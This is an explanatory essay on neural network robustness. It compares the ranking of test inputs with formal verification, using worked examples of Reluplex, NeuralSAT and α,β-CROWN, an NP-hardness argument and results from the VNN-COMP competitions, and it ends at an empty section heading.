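# Adversarial test prioritization and formal verification of neural network robustness: cost, applicability and guarantees

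## The robustness question and the argument for testing instead of proving

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or handwritten digits into 0 to 9. A classifier that does well on ordinary test images can still change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for people to see. Researchers examine this weakness in two ways. Formal verification, which grew out of program analysis, tries to prove that no small change to a given input alters the answer. Test prioritization, which comes from software testing, gives no proof but orders a pool of test inputs so that testers reach the misclassified ones first. Papers on prioritization often present it as the practical choice, arguing that proofs take too much computation and cover too little.

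### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Take a network that reads digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwriting. Its input x is a list of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, and its output f(x) is a list of ten scores, one per digit. In between, the network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights and adds a list of constants, the biases; training on labelled images fixes both. Between layers sits a simple nonlinear function, most often ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. At the end, a function called softmax turns the scores s₁, …, s₁₀ into positive numbers that sum to one:

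pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₁₀))

With only two classes, softmax would turn scores of 2 and 0 into 0.88 and 0.12. People read these numbers as probabilities, though a network can give a wrong class a very high value. The predicted class is the one with the largest entry, written argmax f(x). Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the prediction.

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name and treated the search for such inputs as an optimization problem, which is to find the smallest change r for which the network puts x + r in a chosen wrong class, while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The search could only approximate the smallest change, but it found a nearly indistinguishable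 adversarial example for every image tried, on every network studied. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of networks, in which many tiny pixel changes that push the same way add up. The paper used this explanation to derive a fast attack that shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the network's error. After more than a decade of defences, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still judges networks to be far less robust than human vision.

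"Slightly" needs a measure. The survey by Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, goes through the usual ones: the L₀ norm counts the changed pixels, L₁ and L₂ accumulate the changes over the whole image, and L∞ records the largest change to any single pixel. Verification work mostly uses L∞. Under it, a limit of ε = 0.03 lets all 784 pixels move at once, each by up to 0.03. Local robustness at x is then the following property, here in the form that *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) gives it:

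for all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε: argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

Meng and colleagues point out that a negligible ε makes the property uninformative about the network, while a large one includes images so different from x that a change of class is reasonable. The formula also checks only whether the network's classifications match each other, not whether they are correct. A network that classifies a 7 and every nearby image as a 1 is therefore locally robust at that 7, even though all those classifications are wrong. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, instead require the correct class over the whole region. The two versions are equivalent for an image that the network classifies correctly.

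### All points and tried points

Local robustness is hard to prove because it must hold for all the allowed changes to an input. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit can only stay as it is or move by one grey level in a fixed direction, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. Testing can refute local robustness by finding one misclassified image, but a million correctly classified images would not prove it, because each test checks only one input.

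Random trials are a particularly weak test of robustness. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel made the network misclassify every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. They describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely hits.

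A directed search finds adversarial examples far more often than random trials do, but failing to find one still doesn't prove that none exist. Salvatore and colleagues make this point about robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly throughout the ε-region. Nobody can search the region exhaustively, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. The count is an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of two attacks on four image classifiers trained to resist attacks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ε = 4/255. One attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that raise the network's error and returns to the allowed region after each.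 The other was AutoAttack, an ensemble of several attacks. One of the classifiers, ResNet-101, kept 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, so at least 43 photographs that withstood PGD had adversarial examples within ε. The gap was 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points for the other three networks. These figures don't show that AutoAttack found every vulnerable photograph.

A proof of local robustness covers every input in its region but none outside it. For example, a proof for one image of a handwritten 7 at ε = 0.03 does not establish robustness for a different image of a 7, or for the same image at ε = 0.04.

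### What an attack, a verifier and a ranking take in and give out

An attack on the digit network takes the network, one image (a 7, say), the image's correct label and a distance limit ε. If it succeeds, it returns an altered image within ε of the original that the network classifies as something else. Anyone can check this result by measuring the distance and running the network once. If the attack fails, it returns nothing, and the user cannot tell whether no adversarial example exists or the search missed one. Many attacks follow the network's gradients and so need its weights. Others use evolutionary search and need only the network's outputs, as Reznik and colleagues note.

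A verifier takes a query, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, define as a network, a property and a time limit. Their example is an MNIST classifier with one image and one ε. The competition's format states the property as a description of a counterexample. For an image of a 7, a counterexample is an image within ε of it for which one of the other nine digits scores highest. If the verifier shows that no such image exists, it has proved local robustness. If it finds one, it returns that image, which is an adversarial example like any that an attack might find. If time runs out or the method is too coarse to decide, the result is unknown. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) writes these three answers as 1, −1 and 0. Checking a hundred images takes a hundred queries, and for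 each of them a verifier of the kind that Meng and colleagues survey needs the network's structure and weights.

A ranking method takes a pool of test images and the network, or at least its outputs, and reorders the images. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) adopts the definition of the task from conventional software testing, which is to find the ordering of a set of tests that scores highest on a given function. The usual score, which *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses, is the average percentage of fault detection (APFD). It rises as misclassified inputs move towards the front. Testers cannot compute APFD in advance because they do not yet know which inputs the network misclassifies, so ranking methods sort by a proxy. DeepGini places an image with softmax output (0.5, 0.5) ahead of one with (0.9, 0.1), on the reasoning that a network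 errs more often when its output probabilities are closer to equal.

The ordering does not show whether the network misclassifies any particular image, so someone still has to compare the network's answers with the true labels, starting from the front. The definition of a ranking also does not include ε or a region. Ranking cannot add images to the pool, so if the pool has no adversarial version of the 7, a team that wants to rank one must first run an attack to create it.

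### The argument in five premises

In the introduction to *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) argue for ranking test inputs. They list the methods software engineers use to examine networks: criteria for how much of a network the tests exercise, the generation of adversarial inputs, and formal verification by SMT solving, in which a program decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. They object that these methods "often entail high computational costs" and apply only to "a limited range of DNNs [deep neural networks] and properties". The objection covers testing as well as verification, though the part about limited range fits verification best. The computation needed to run the networks limits testing further. They conclude that testers need a smaller set of inputs that are good at revealing faults, and they propose a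 ranking method that works without access to the network's internals.

Wang, Chen and colleagues had already made this complaint in 2021, in *RobOT*. They credited verification with substantial progress but called it expensive in general and able to scale only to limited model structures and properties. Their framework generates tests, selects among them and retrains the network on the selection, so ranking is only one part of it.

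Neither paper numbers its premises or spells out every step. Written out in full, the argument needs five:

1. Verification costs too much computation.
2. Verification handles only some networks.
3. Verification handles only some properties.
4. A ranking brings failures forward cheaply.
5. Finding failures early serves the purpose that a proof would have served.

Researchers who work on verification support the first premise. Meng and colleagues write that formal verification usually takes more resources than traditional testing, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that complete verification of challenging properties often remains infeasible within reasonable computing budgets. That finding covers only challenging properties, and not all of them. The premise has to hold for the network and query at hand, and a tester with a small digit network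 and a modest ε may face no such obstacle.

The third premise is that formal verification can handle only some properties, but local robustness is one of them. Wang and colleagues use it as their example of such a property, and it is the property an adversarial example violates. Verification therefore applies to the question of whether small changes to an input can fool a classifier, and the premise is an objection only for users who want to check a different property.

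The meaning of "cheaply" in the fourth premise depends on what a ranking saves. For Feng and colleagues, it saves human labelling. They cite ImageNet, whose labels took more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries about nine years, and call the time needed to run a network on the tests negligible by comparison. Li and colleagues also argue from labelling costs, without appealing to the expense of verification, and *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) appeals to limited testing budgets. These arguments for ranking would hold even if verification took little computation and worked on every network. Rahman and Eisty instead emphasize the computation needed to run the network being tested. They have some reason to do so for adversarial inputs, where the labelling argument is much weaker. An attack starts from an image with a known label, and the altered image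 inherits that label, as Rahman and Eisty themselves assume when they count failures. For these inputs, ranking therefore saves mostly computation, which Feng and colleagues considered negligible.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which gets the least discussion. Wang and colleagues come closest to stating it when they write that their test metrics can provide "strong evidence on the model robustness after testing". However, they define robustness empirically, as the network's accuracy on adversarial examples that a given attack makes from a given validation set. Tests measure this directly because it concerns only the points tried, but under the "for all" definition, results at those points must serve as evidence about untried points too. Rahman and Eisty instead promise faster detection of failures and guidance for retraining. A proof supplies neither of these benefits, but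 they don't give a developer assurance about a whole region.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Any one of the first three, if true of a particular network and question, is enough to rule out verification, but the last two must both hold before a ranking can replace it. A verifier that needs the weights cannot be used on a network behind a paid interface that returns only class labels, however much computing power is available. On a small open network, the cost premise may fail while a ranking still works well. A ranking may also do no better than a random order even where the cost premise holds. And a ranking may put every failure in the pool at the front of the queue while the network still misreads some altered 7 outside the pool.

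## How a verifier proves or refutes robustness

A verifier covers a whole region at once by translating the query into arithmetic constraints that describe a counterexample, then checking whether any input satisfies them. Some verifiers were developed from SMT solvers and search combinations of cases. Others calculate limits on the network's output and divide the problem only where those limits are too loose. The strongest current tools combine the two approaches.

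### From a query to constraints

The translation is easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand. This one has a single input x, two ReLUs called a and b, and a single output h(x):

a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(x − 0.5)
h(x) = a − b

The query is whether h(x) is at most 0.6 for every x from −1 to 1. A graph of h shows that it is, because the output is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Nobody can draw such a graph for a network with 784 inputs, so a verifier works from four groups of constraints instead.

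1. The input region: −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. For an image, each pixel gets its own pair of limits, which keep it within ε of its original value.
2. The linear equations of each layer. The weights and biases enter as constants. Here the equations are the two ReLU inputs, x and x − 0.5, and the output y = a − b.
3. An either-or condition for each ReLU. Either x ≤ 0 and a = 0 (the ReLU is inactive), or x > 0 and a = x (it is active). The condition for b has the same form.
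4. The negated property: y > 0.6. For an image of a 7, this constraint requires some other digit to score at least as high as the 7.

Any x that meets all four constraints is a counterexample. If no x can, the constraints are unsatisfiable and the property holds throughout the region. Most tools report this result as "unsat", which for a robustness query means that the network is robust in that region.

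The most direct way to check the constraints is to go through every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Within each combination the constraints are linear, so standard methods can solve them. The table shows this check for the claim "at most 0.6" and for a second claim, "at most 0.4".

| ReLU a | ReLU b | Values of x | h(x) | Above 0.6? | Above 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | 0 | no | no |
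| active | inactive | 0 to 0.5 | x | no | yes, when x > 0.4 |
| active | active | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| inactive | active | none | – | no | no |

The last row is empty because x cannot be at most 0 and also greater than 0.5. No row allows an output above 0.6, so the first claim is true. The input x = 0.5 is a counterexample to the second claim because h(0.5) = 0.5.

Each additional ReLU doubles the number of rows. Meng and colleagues write out a network with four ReLUs in this form and get 16 combinations. With 300 ReLUs there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They also describe an encoding that replaces the either-or with a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input z and output r, and a constant M larger than any size z can reach, the constraints are:

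r ≥ z, r ≥ 0, r ≤ z + M·d, r ≤ M·(1 − d)

Setting d = 0 forces r = z, and setting d = 1 forces r = 0. This turns the query into a mixed-integer program, for which general solvers exist. The combinations remain, but the solver now handles them.

### Searching a grid of points

DLV, an early verifier introduced in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), makes the problem finite in a different way. It replaces the continuous region around an image with a grid of points and searches the grid with Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver. The search can start at the pixels or at the values in a hidden layer. DLV allows steps of a fixed size in chosen dimensions and checks whether any sequence of steps changes the predicted class. If none does, it moves to the next layer, works out a region there that covers the previous one, chooses finer steps and searches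 again. It stops when it finds a change of class or reaches the output layer.

A grid can miss a change of class within a region, as it did in DLV's smallest experiment. The network classified points in a plane as above or below a curve, and the region extended one unit in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11). A grid with one-unit steps had nine points, all in the same class, but the region also contained points in the other class. DLV found one of those only after it moved to the first hidden layer.

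The search is exhaustive only if the steps are "minimal", meaning that no change of class can go undetected between neighbouring points. Huang and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient, but they acknowledge that computing minimal steps is impractical. Digital images have a natural smallest step, one grey level, but it leaves too many combinations to try. DLV also limits the dimensions it changes. In the MNIST experiments it varied at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer, so a "safe" result does not cover changes to the others.

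### Reluplex and the repair of broken ReLUs

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, objected that irregularities could lie between the points that DLV checks, and they kept the region continuous. They started from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for deciding whether a set of linear constraints can all hold. Simplex gives every variable a trial value, then repeatedly adjusts values that break their limits. It stops when every value is within its limits or when no adjustment can help.

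Simplex has no means of handling an either-or condition. Reluplex adds one by giving each ReLU two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and letting them disagree for a while. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). They ask whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. The search goes as follows:

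1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is below its lower limit, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so one of them must rise. Reluplex sets the output of ReLU(x) to 0.5.
3. That ReLU is now broken, because its input is still 0. Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
4. The input of ReLU(x) is x itself, so x becomes 0.5. The input of ReLU(−x) becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

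All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is the answer. The search finished without splitting any ReLU into active and inactive cases.

Repairs can also repeat without making progress, so when Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem in two, with the ReLU active in one half and inactive in the other. As it works, it also derives tighter limits on the variables. If these limits restrict a ReLU's input to only positive or only negative values, that ReLU doesn't need a split. In the experiments, Reluplex often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs. It also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits is responsible, Reluplex can undo the three later ones together.

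The test networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, were 45 prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues checked the local robustness of one network at five points and five distances. At one point, Reluplex found adversarial inputs at distances of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved that none existed at 0.025 or 0.01, so the largest distance at which the network is robust there is between 0.025 and 0.05. A proof is needed only for the lower bound, since an attack could have found the upper one.

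### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

SMT solvers owe much of their speed to clause learning. When a combination of choices fails, the solver works out which of them caused the failure and records a clause that rules out that combination from then on. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) argues that Reluplex lost most of this benefit by handling the either-or conditions inside its arithmetic solver. The paper's own verifier, NeuralSAT, handles them outside the arithmetic solver. It gives each ReLU a variable that is true when the ReLU is active and false when it is inactive, and alternates between choosing values for these variables and checking whether the arithmetic still permits a counterexample.

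They illustrate the procedure with a network that has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2:

p = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = −p + q − 1

The claim is that y is never positive, so NeuralSAT looks for an input with y > 0.

1. Before it has fixed any ReLU, NeuralSAT calculates that y is at most 1. A counterexample is still possible, so it tries making q inactive.
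2. With q = 0, y can be at most −1, which contradicts y > 0. NeuralSAT records the clause "q is active" and withdraws its choice.
3. The clause makes q active, which means x₁ + x₂ > 1. The upper limit on y is now 0.5, so a counterexample remains possible. However, the new constraint also keeps the input of p at 0.5 or more, so p must be active too.
4. With both ReLUs active, y equals 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which never exceeds −0.5. This is another contradiction, and NeuralSAT has no choices left to withdraw. It returns "unsat", and the claim is proved.

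NeuralSAT made only one choice in this run and never had to try p inactive. Learned clauses can reduce the search much more in a big network, because a clause found in one part of the search applies everywhere else. With n ReLUs, a clause that involves c of them can exclude up to 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ combinations. In the largest problem Duong and colleagues tested, n was 62,464 and the clauses involved 16 ReLUs on average.

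NeuralSAT also restarts when a search takes too long. It discards its choices but keeps the clauses it has learned, then splits the ReLUs in a different order. On 60 hard queries about classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, NeuralSAT proved 58 of the properties with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of clause learning by itself. VeriStable, the verifier presented in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), builds on the same search procedure.

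### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

NeuralSAT's run depended on upper bounds for y that held for every input still under consideration. Some verifiers rely mainly on such bounds. If an upper bound on h over the whole input range is at most 0.6, the claim follows without splitting any ReLU.

Interval bounds are the simplest kind. They replace every number in the network with a range:

- x lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1.
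- x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so b lies between 0 and 0.5.
- a − b is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1.

The bound of 1 is correct but too loose to prove the claim. It combines a = 1, which requires x = 1, with b = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.5, because interval arithmetic ignores that a and b depend on the same x. Fixing each ReLU as active or inactive doesn't solve the problem. Between x = 0.5 and x = 1, both are active and h is exactly 0.5, but the intervals still give an upper bound of 1. Interval arithmetic can prove the claim only if the verifier splits the range of x into at least five pieces, which is easy with one input but infeasible with the 784 inputs of an MNIST image.

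Linear relaxation keeps x in the calculation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, sort ReLUs by the range of their input z, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. If l is at least 0, the output equals z. If u is at most 0, the output is 0. A ReLU whose range has 0 in its interior is unstable, and the verifier encloses its bent graph between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1

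The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the bend, and the verifier may choose its slope α.

Both ReLUs in h are unstable. An upper bound on a − b needs the upper line for a and the lower line for b. For a, l = −1 and u = 1, so a ≤ (x + 1)/2. For b, the lower line is α(x − 0.5). Together they give:

h(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its maximum is at one end of the range. With α = 0 the maximum is 1, no better than the interval bound, and with α = 1 it is 1.5. The best choice is α = 0.5, which makes the line flat at 0.75, because a smaller α raises the value at x = 1 and a larger one raises it at x = −1. The linear relaxation therefore leaves the claim of 0.6 unproved.

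For a network with many layers, the CROWN method starts at the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until only a linear function of the input is left. A short formula then gives the minimum or maximum of that function over the ε-region. The substitution requires a range for the input of every hidden ReLU, which CROWN computes beforehand by the same procedure. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, note that the bounds are exact at the linear layers and lose precision only at the nonlinear functions. Meng and colleagues point out that this loss accumulates with depth.

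The verifier can tune the slopes with the gradient methods used to train networks, a refinement known as α-CROWN. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the tuning early can leave the bound looser than necessary but still valid.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can split an unstable ReLU into its active and inactive cases and calculate a new bound for each. It repeats this for any case that remains unproved, a method called branch and bound. For *h*, one split is enough. Splitting *a* divides the range at *x* = 0.

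- For x from −1 to 0, a is 0. The input of b is now between −1.5 and −0.5, so b is 0 as well. The upper bound on h is 0.
- For x from 0 to 1, a equals x exactly. ReLU b is still unstable, but the slope α = 1 gives h(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Both bounds are below 0.6, so the claim holds for every x from −1 to 1.

The same bounds do not settle the claim "at most 0.4". They prove it for x up to 0, but on the other half they only give a bound of 0.5. This does not refute the claim, because the bound may be loose. Refuting it requires an actual input that violates it, and many verifiers run an attack first to look for one. The relaxation can also suggest candidates. If a linear programming solver uses both extreme lower lines for b at once, b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5, the relaxed version of h on the full range from −1 to 1 peaks at x = 0.5 with a value of 0.75. The real network outputs 0.5 at that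 point, which refutes "at most 0.4". For the claim "at most 0.6", the same candidate is a false alarm, because the relaxed value exceeds the limit but the real output does not.

Researchers call such a false alarm a spurious counterexample. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use it to decide which ReLU to split. At x = 0.5, the upper line puts a at 0.75 when its true value is 0.5, whereas the lower limit on b is exact. The error comes entirely from a, so they would split a. Picking the ReLU with the widest input range would not settle the choice, because both ranges have a width of 2. In an example from the paper, the ReLU with the widest range is the wrong choice because its range has a width of 20 but its error at the spurious counterexample is only 1, while another ReLU has a width of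 8 and an error of 2. Li and colleagues report that their rule reduces the number of cases and the verification time compared with established rules.

Once a split fixes a ReLU as active or inactive, CROWN can replace it with the correct straight line, but it still takes the maximum over the whole input region, without applying the condition that defines the case. In the empty row of the table above, a is inactive, which requires x ≤ 0, and b is active, which requires x ≥ 0.5. CROWN substitutes a = 0 and b = x − 0.5 and obtains h(x) ≤ 0.5 − x, which reaches 1.5 at x = −1. This is above 0.6, and no unstable ReLU remains to be split.

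β-CROWN, the method that *Beta-CROWN* introduced, restores the missing conditions. It multiplies each one by a number β that is at least 0 and adds it to the bound:

h(x) ≤ 0.5 − x + β₁(0 − x) + β₂(x − 0.5)

For any x that meets both conditions, the added terms are zero or positive, so the bound remains valid. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2, the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.5, which is enough to prove robustness in this case. Larger multipliers can lower the bound without limit, so the case contains no inputs. Linear programming solvers can also use such conditions, but they are slower than β-CROWN and hard to run on graphics processors. β-CROWN runs well on graphics processors and can process many cases at once.

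The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after these two sets of adjustable numbers, which it tunes while branch and bound divides the problem. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the version that won the 2025 verification competition also uses cutting planes, extra constraints that tighten the relaxation, and solves some smaller networks as mixed-integer programs. NeuralSAT, which came second, calculates its bounds with LiRPA, the approach on which α,β-CROWN is built.

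### Which verifiers are sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it settles every query, given enough time. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that always returns "unknown" is also sound.

Interval bounds and CROWN are sound because their upper bounds are never too low and their lower bounds are never too high. They are not complete, because the bounds can be too loose to settle a claim. For example, the linear relaxation cannot prove that h is at most 0.6, because its upper bound never gets below 0.75, however long it runs. Branch and bound can make verification complete for ReLU networks, since a network has finitely many ReLUs to split and is linear within each case once all of them are fixed. CROWN with splitting is still incomplete because it cannot recognize empty cases. Wang and colleagues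 prove in *Beta-CROWN* that their method with branch and bound is both sound and complete.

| Method or tool | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, CROWN | yes | no |
| DLV | only if its steps are minimal | only for the grid it searches |
| Reluplex | yes | yes, for ReLU networks |
| NeuralSAT | yes | yes, for ReLU networks |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound | yes | yes, for ReLU networks |
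| PyRAT | yes | yes, for ReLU networks |

Huang and colleagues describe minimal steps as a condition for completeness because they treat DLV as a search that should find every adversarial example. In a proof of robustness, the condition concerns soundness, since a missed adversarial example means a false proof. Katz and colleagues prove both soundness and completeness for the Reluplex procedure, but the proof does not cover the rounded arithmetic their program uses. The entry for PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, is based on its developers' description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues. The same report describes NNV, which has several modes. Some calculate exact or over-approximated sets of outputs, but another uses a statistical method and offers only probabilistic guarantees, so a user needs to know which mode produced a result.

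Completeness also assumes unlimited time, but every real query has a time limit. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with one of the larger convolutional networks in their comparison. CROWN alone proved robustness for 42.1% of the images, and β-CROWN with branch and bound raised this to 51.6%. An attack showed that the network could be robust on at most 55.0%. This left 34 images (3.4%) with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

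## What verification costs

The argument for ranking starts from the premise that verification takes too much computation. Complexity theory supports this premise in the worst case, because no known method settles every query about a ReLU network in a reasonable time. Measured running times are often much shorter. In the 2025 and 2026 competitions, the best verifier settled more than 90% of queries, mostly with time limits of a few minutes or less. The total computation rises again when a user wants an answer for every image in a test set.

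### A logic problem written as a network

In the worst case, verifying a ReLU network is about as hard as solving a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each join three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. With v variables there are 2ᵛ choices, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that its solutions are quick to check and that a computer can quickly translate any other problem with this feature into it. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, by translating 3-SAT formulas into networks.

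SAT ReLU, a set of competition queries that Kaulen and colleagues describe, uses such a translation. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 random formulas that can be true and 50 that cannot, and turned each into a network with one ReLU per clause and two per variable. A small formula shows how a translation of that size can work:

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)

Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause is true if its three terms add up to at least 1. ReLU(1 − sum) is therefore 0 for a true clause and 1 for a false one, and the network subtracts these values from 1:

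y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)

For the input (1, 0, 0), both ReLUs output 0 and y₁ is 1, so the formula is true. For (1, 1, 0), the second clause is false and y₁ is 0.

The inputs can also take values such as 0.5, which have no meaning in logic. If every input is 0.5, the terms of any clause add up to 1.5, and y₁ is 1 even for a formula that can never be true. A second output excludes such inputs. It adds up the following term for every variable:

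ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)

The term is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The verifier then searches for an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. Any such input gives values that make the formula true, and a proof that none exists shows that the formula can never be true.

Local robustness is no easier to verify. Suppose a classifier gives one class a constant score of 1 and the other class the score y₁ − y₂. Within the input range, y₁ never exceeds 1 and y₂ is never negative, so the second class can tie with the first only where y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0. The point where every input is 0.5 belongs to the first class. If a tie counts as a change of class, the network is locally robust at that point for ε = 0.5 exactly when the formula can never be true. A verifier that answered every robustness query quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

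Branch and bound can produce 2ⁿ cases for n unstable ReLUs. The largest SAT ReLU formulas have 100 variables and 500 clauses, which makes 700 ReLUs and, if all were unstable, about 5 × 10²¹⁰ cases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) likewise relates worst-case computation to the number of nonlinear functions in the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that replacing ReLUs with smooth functions makes the problem at least as hard. Only incomplete verifiers avoid the exponential growth.

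A given query may still be quick to settle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that four verifiers settled all 100 SAT ReLU queries, with time limits averaging about 100 seconds per query. Another verifier, PyRAT, found a counterexample for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved that none exists for only 39 of the other 50, up from 9 a year earlier.

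The amount of computation verification takes also depends on how a network is written. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, adds unstable ReLUs to a network without changing the function it computes, and this makes the same property harder to prove.

### Settled and open queries in the competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, measures what they achieve with a fixed budget. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ran all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Teams could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, or one of two with a graphics processor but fewer virtual processors. Whoever proposes a benchmark, which is a set of related queries, sets the time limit for each query. The limits can total at most six hours per benchmark, enough for six queries of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes.

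A verifier gains ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Each benchmark counts equally in the final score, however many queries it has. Finishing early earns no extra points, so the scores measure how many queries a verifier settles within the time limits rather than how fast it is.

α,β-CROWN, the 2025 winner, settled 2,575 queries in the regular track, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. The 16 benchmarks in that track had 2,699 queries in total, so 124 of them (4.6%) remained open. It won again in 2026, when Ladner and colleagues counted 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples among 3,373 queries. That left 209 (6.2%) without a correct answer.

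These averages hide large differences between benchmarks. In 2025, 1,080 of the queries came from safeNLP, whose sentence classifiers have only 128 ReLUs each. α,β-CROWN settled every one of them, with a limit of 20 seconds per query. Nearly all the open queries concerned the local robustness of image classifiers:

| Benchmark | What the networks classify | Queries per year | Open in 2025 | Open in 2026 |
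|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 200 | 71 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | photographs, 200 classes | 200 | 25 | 23 |
| CORA | digits and small photographs | 180 | 27 | 28 |
| ViT | small photographs, 10 classes | 200 | 75 (extended track) | 77 |
| Challenging Certified Training | photographs | 60 | not in the competition | 22 |

CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and CORA accounted for 123 of the 124 open queries in 2025, or 21% of all queries in those three benchmarks. In 2026, the five benchmarks in the table accounted for 190 of the 209 open queries, or 23% of all queries in those five. The overall share of open queries rose mainly because ViT moved into the regular track. Without ViT, the 2026 share would have been 4.2%. The improvement on CIFAR-100 may be partly due to chance, because the benchmark uses randomly selected images.

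The share of image-classifier queries left open depends partly on how the benchmarks' designers chose the queries. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that CROWN can prove robust without any splitting. For ViT, they also removed images for which an attack found an adversarial example. A random sample of test images would contain more easy cases.

Other choices make the competition easier than practical use. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the ViT designers made their networks shallow and narrow because larger ones are hard to verify. Teams can also tune their tools beforehand, though not on the final queries. NeuralSAT still came fourth in 2026 without such tuning. The 95% success rate of 2025 therefore poorly predicts how a verifier will do on a user's own network.

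### Counterexamples are cheaper than proofs

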